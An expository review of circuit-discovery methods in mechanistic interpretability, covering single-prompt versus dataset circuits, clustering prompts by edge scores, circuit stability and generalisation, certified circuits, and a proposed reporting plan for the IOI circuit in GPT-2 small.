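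Edge scores from one prompt do not reliably identify that prompt's circuit. In GPT-2 small, circuits of 1,000 edges found on single IOI prompts recovered less than half of the model's performance on average, while one circuit for the whole dataset recovered about 65%. On astronomy questions in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, circuits found with EAP-IG did better than randomly chosen edges only when they included about 100,000 of the model's 386,713 edges. Wu and Barez attribute these results to noisy gradients, which can give an irrelevant edge a high score on one prompt, and to scoring edges one by one, which ignores how they work together. Averaging over a dataset reduces the effect of accidental high scores.

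As a remedy, the researchers have a language model write nine paraphrases of each exam question. They score the edges separately on each of the ten versions, build a circuit from each set of scores, run all ten circuits on the original question and keep the one with the highest NDF. On MMLU, circuits of 5,000 edges chosen this way had an average NDF of 0.6. EAP-IG needed about 200,000 edges to reach that level when it used only the original question. Averaging the scores over the ten versions did no better than using the original question alone, possibly because averaging lowers the scores of edges that matter only for that question.

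Choosing the best of ten circuits by its score on one prompt, then reporting that same score, favours lucky matches. Adding more paraphrases can raise this score but never lower it, whether or not the circuits improve. A small circuit can also match the model on one prompt by chance, as the 31-edge agreement circuit probably did. Testing the chosen circuit on paraphrases not used to choose it would help expose chance matches.

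The IOI experiment suggests that single-prompt circuits reflect more than chance. Its nine "paraphrases" were other IOI prompts chosen at random. Wu and Barez compared the circuits from one prompt and its nine paraphrases with the circuit for the whole dataset, using about 500 edges for each. All eleven circuits shared 66 edges, whereas random circuits of this size would almost certainly share none. Another 23 edges were in every circuit except the one found on the original prompt. The prompts therefore seem to share a core set of edges that scoring a single prompt only partly recovers.

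They also tested whether a more faithful circuit is more useful for steering, which means changing a model's internal state to alter its behaviour. They chose 32 prompts on which GPT-2 small showed strong gender bias and for which at least one of ten circuits had an NDF above 0.8. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that breaks activations down into features people can label, to find gender-related features in the most and least faithful circuits for each prompt, then set those features to zero. This reduced the bias by 0.810 logits with the most faithful circuits and 0.234 with the least faithful. In probability, the reductions were only 0.063 and 0.011 from a starting bias of 0.542, so even the most faithful circuits left most of the bias in place.

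### Letting edge scores sort the prompts

Rai and colleagues propose a compromise, which is to sort the prompts into groups before looking for circuits. Their method, DCD-Cluster (DCD stands for data-driven circuit discovery), has four steps:

1. Score every edge separately on each prompt.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of edges that holds 99% of the total absolute score. If five edges score 50, 30, 15, 4.5 and 0.5, the first four hold 99.5%, so they get a 1 and the last gets a 0.
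3. Compress these long lists of ones and zeros to 20 numbers per prompt with principal component analysis, and group similar prompts with k-means clustering.
4. Find one circuit for each group with an existing method such as EAP-IG.

The marking step discards the strength and sign of each score. Two prompts that use the same edges in opposite directions therefore look identical.

In all three mixed datasets that Rai and colleagues tried, the method produced clusters that each contained prompts from only one task. For GPT-2 small, it split a mixture of IOI and sequence completion prompts into four IOI clusters and three sequence completion clusters. The circuit for each cluster worked on that cluster's task and hardly at all on the other. Random groups of prompts gave circuits that worked on both tasks, as the earlier experiment with mixed datasets would suggest.

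Within a task, the clearest results come from the seven pairs of variants whose circuits did not transfer in either direction. DCD-Cluster separated the two variants in all seven. For IOI, every prompt was in a cluster dominated by one variant, and for entity binding 87% to 99% were. In four pairs, the clusters' circuits also clearly worked on different variants, and a fifth pair showed this pattern more weakly. Random splits produced the pattern in two of the seven. For pairs whose circuits transferred in one or both directions, the clusters were not consistently better structured than random splits.

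These tests were somewhat favorable to the method. Rai and colleagues set the number of clusters to the number of variants, because the automatic rule produced too many on these smaller mixtures. A researcher looking for unknown mechanisms would not know that number. The variants in the seven pairs are also easy to tell apart by reading, since they use letters in place of names or ask about different positions in a list. The method would be most useful for prompts that look alike but that the model processes differently, and there is less evidence that it works on those.

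Splitting the data also makes each circuit less certain. If seven equal groups share 600 discovery prompts, each has about 86, and the sampling error of an average edge score is about 2.6 times as large as with all 600. Researchers must then work out what each group has in common and how to assign a new prompt to one. Rai and colleagues leave both problems open and treat the clusters as hypotheses about mechanisms. In favor of grouping, they argue that a circuit's scope should follow the model's computation, and that averaging over a whole task can partly hide a mechanism the model uses on only a few prompts.

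### Is a complete task circuit possible?

Wu and colleagues doubt that a circuit can cover a whole task, because no one can try every template. A researcher who uses a task circuit to steer a model therefore can't be sure how the model will behave on an unfamiliar template.

One example uses two subject-verb agreement prompts whose circuits in GPT-2 small share few edges. Each prompt was run with its own circuit and then with the other prompt's. A positive score means the model favours the right verb form.

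| Prompt | Full model | Its own circuit | The other prompt's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The senators like to watch television shows and | 0.353 | 0.336 | 0.257 |
| The teachers the parent | 0.120 | 0.072 | −0.224 |

The circuit for the teachers prompt works fairly well on the senators prompt. But when the circuit for the senators prompt is used on the teachers prompt, the model favours the wrong verb form. Wu and colleagues conclude that the circuit pushed the model in the opposite direction from the one they intended.

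A circuit with no effect could give the same result. The test fixes every edge outside the circuit at its value for the corrupted prompt, "The teachers the parents", which favours the other verb form. The comparison leaves out the full model's score on that corrupted prompt. In Hanna and colleagues' agreement data, GPT-2 small averages −0.16 on corrupted prompts, so a score of −0.224 may reflect a failure to steer the model rather than a reversal. Such a failure would be unsurprising, because the noun that controls the verb is in a different place in the two prompts.

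The general argument also has a gap, because an unlimited number of templates doesn't imply an unlimited number of circuits. The 15 agreement templates fell into only two clear groups in GPT-2 small, and two circuits might cover many more templates of the same kinds. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know of a principled way yet to tell which templates share a circuit. They suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit, which is close to what DCD-Cluster tries to find. They also suggest using the similarity of circuits across templates as a rough guide to how far to trust an intervention.

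Task circuits can be useful without being complete. Wu and colleagues cite studies in which steering them improved a model's mathematics or changed when it refused requests. An intervention that helps on most prompts can raise the average score on a benchmark even if it fails on some templates. But a safety measure that has to work on every phrasing needs to be tested on templates that weren't used to find the circuit.

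### Do consistent circuits predict generalisation?

If a model has learned a general method for a task, one might expect it to use much the same edges on every version of the task. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, tests this by dividing tasks into subtasks and scoring every edge on each subtask. The similarity of two subtasks is the rank correlation between their edge scores, so the comparison needs no cut-off for which edges count. A model's circuit is stable if the average similarity between subtasks is high.

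For addition, Sun divided the problems by the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight, which gave 64 subtasks. In Gemma-2-2B, linking subtasks with a correlation of at least 0.6 produced roughly five clusters. Problems with the longer number first were mostly in different clusters from those with the longer number second, although the order doesn't change the sum. Order also affected accuracy, with the model solving 70% of problems in which a six-digit number came before a two-digit one, but only 47% when the two-digit number came first.

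A difference in edge scores is not enough to predict a difference in accuracy. Adding a one-digit number to an eight-digit one and adding an eight-digit number to a one-digit one fall in different clusters, yet their accuracies are 69% and 71%.

The study of Boolean expressions shows that more similar edge scores aren't always better. In expressions that contain only "not", "True" and "False", parentheses never change the answer, but Phi-1.5 had different edge scores with and without them, and its performance fell by 40% when Sun added them. In expressions with "and" or "or", parentheses can change the answer, and the edge scores also differed, but performance was more stable. A researcher therefore has to decide in advance which differences should matter, or almost any result can seem to confirm the theory.

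A third experiment had two larger models judge whether statements about sports are plausible. Asking them to reason step by step raised both their accuracy and the stability of their circuits. The subtasks were five random parts of one dataset, so the result is mainly about how circuits vary between random samples. Step-by-step prompting changed accuracy and stability together, as the choice of subtask did in the other experiments, so Sun's evidence is a correlation in a few models and tasks. It supports using unstable circuits as a sign of where to look for errors, but it doesn't establish that making circuits more consistent would make a model generalise better.

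### What reporting standards can and cannot catch

Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting a measure of stability with every circuit. Researchers would resample the dataset at least 100 times, repeat the discovery each time, and report the variation in circuit error and the average Jaccard index between the circuits. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average index is above 0.8. Of the eight combinations of task and model discussed earlier, only one meets this threshold under bootstrap resampling, and its circuit has a single edge.

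A fixed floor treats large and small circuits differently. Two circuits of seven edges fail if each has one edge that the other lacks, whereas two circuits of 1,000 edges can each have 111 such edges and still reach 0.8. The index is therefore most useful when researchers also report circuit size. It does not measure faithfulness. A large dataset that always contains the same mix of templates can also give a stable circuit that combines several mechanisms.

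Méloux and colleagues also ask researchers to vary the corrupted prompt and disclose their settings, which can change the circuit found. In one of their Greater-Than comparisons on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a 28-edge circuit from summed scores and a 10-edge circuit from median scores disagreed with the model on 19% and 20% of prompts but shared only about three edges. The two analyses also used different replacement activations, but changing only those had a much smaller effect when scores were summed, so the use of the median probably explains most of the difference.

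Another remedy is to keep only edges that recur across resampled datasets. Nikankin and colleagues combined such a filter with two other changes to edge selection. Their methods found more faithful circuits than earlier methods did on several tasks and models in the MIB benchmark, but that result doesn't isolate the effect of the filter. *Certified Circuits* offers a mathematical guarantee for a related procedure. The paper covers image models, as well as GPT-2 small on IOI, a harder version of IOI and a version of Greater-Than.

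In each of 1,000 runs, the procedure deletes each prompt with probability p before it finds a circuit. It keeps an edge if the evidence shows that the edge's chance of selection exceeds a threshold τ. With 99.9% confidence, the decision to keep it would then be the same for any dataset that differs from the original by at most r added, removed or replaced prompts, where

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

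and the brackets mean rounding down. For IOI, p was 0.95 and τ was 0.90, which gives r = 9. The dataset had 100 prompts, so an average run used only five of them, and an edge had to appear in more than nine out of ten such runs.

The resulting IOI circuit answered every test prompt correctly with 12.9% of the model's edges, whereas ordinary EAP-IG needed 30%. On Greater-Than, the figures were 1% and 4%. These results may somewhat overstate the gains, because the researchers chose p and τ for each task by the accuracy of the resulting circuits. The largest guarantees are also hard to interpret because they use p = 0.99, which, with 100 prompts, leaves about 37% of the runs with no prompts at all.

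A guarantee against nine changes doesn't cover a new template, because rewriting all 100 prompts counts as 100 replacements. *Certified Circuits* tests this case, without a guarantee, by adding distracting clauses to the IOI prompts. The certified circuits still reached 100% accuracy, but they then needed almost half of the model's edges. Certification thus deals with sampling error, and the effect of rewording has to be tested separately.

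### A reporting plan for IOI

The plan below would test how template, token position and corrupted prompt affect the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. It has a baseline and four runs that each change one thing. The templates come from the list that Wu and colleagues used, with A as the right answer and B as the repeated name.

| Run | Template | Positions | Names replaced in the corrupted prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
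| Baseline | Then, A and B went to the [place]. B gave a [object] to | Added up | Third only |
| Wording | After A and B went to the [place], B gave a [object] to | Added up | Third only |
| Name order | Then, B and A went to the [place]. B gave a [object] to | Added up | Third only |
| Position | As in the baseline | Kept separate | Third only |
| Contrast | As in the baseline | Added up | All three |

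For each run, the researcher creates five datasets of 1,000 prompts with fresh names, places and objects, and finds a circuit on each at several fixed sizes, such as 200, 500 and 1,000 edges. The scoring method, selection rule and ablation stay the same, except that the position run also needs scores for edges between tokens. If the researcher saves the edge scores for every prompt, the 100 bootstrap samples take little compute, because each only requires new averages. The researcher can also run DCD-Cluster on the saved scores to check whether the prompts divide by wording, by name order or in some unexpected way.

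The five baseline circuits form ten pairs, whose overlap shows how much the circuit changes from sampling alone. Suppose their average Jaccard index is 0.80, and the baseline circuits have an index of 0.79 with those from the wording run and 0.55 with those from the name-order run. The new wording would then have made almost no difference beyond sampling, while name order would have made a large one. (These numbers are invented.)

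For the position run, the researcher first lists each edge once, at however many positions it appears, and compares that list with the baseline circuit. To compare sizes, the researcher counts each baseline edge 15 times, because the prompt has 15 tokens and the baseline circuit keeps the edge at all of them. This run needs no schema because the baseline prompts all have the same form.

The position and contrast runs use the same clean prompts as the baseline. The model therefore processes those prompts identically in all three runs, so any systematic difference between the circuits comes from the method. A difference can reflect a change in the model's mechanism only in the wording and name-order runs.

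To check whether circuits transfer between templates, the researcher tests the circuits from the baseline, wording and name-order runs on 200 new prompts from each of the three templates. The report should give faithfulness as a ratio of totals, along with the absolute error on each prompt. A transfer counts as a failure only if circuits found on another template do worse than those found on the tested template, and the gap is larger than the differences among the tested template's own circuits. Those differences include the effect of using new discovery prompts, which the noise floor of Rai and colleagues leaves out.

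If name order makes a difference, the researcher repeats the baseline and name-order runs with all three names replaced, so that the circuits can also include components that process the first two names. A difference that appears with both kinds of corrupted input is a better reason to look for two mechanisms. One way to look for them is to swap the output of the S-Inhibition Heads between the two kinds of prompt.
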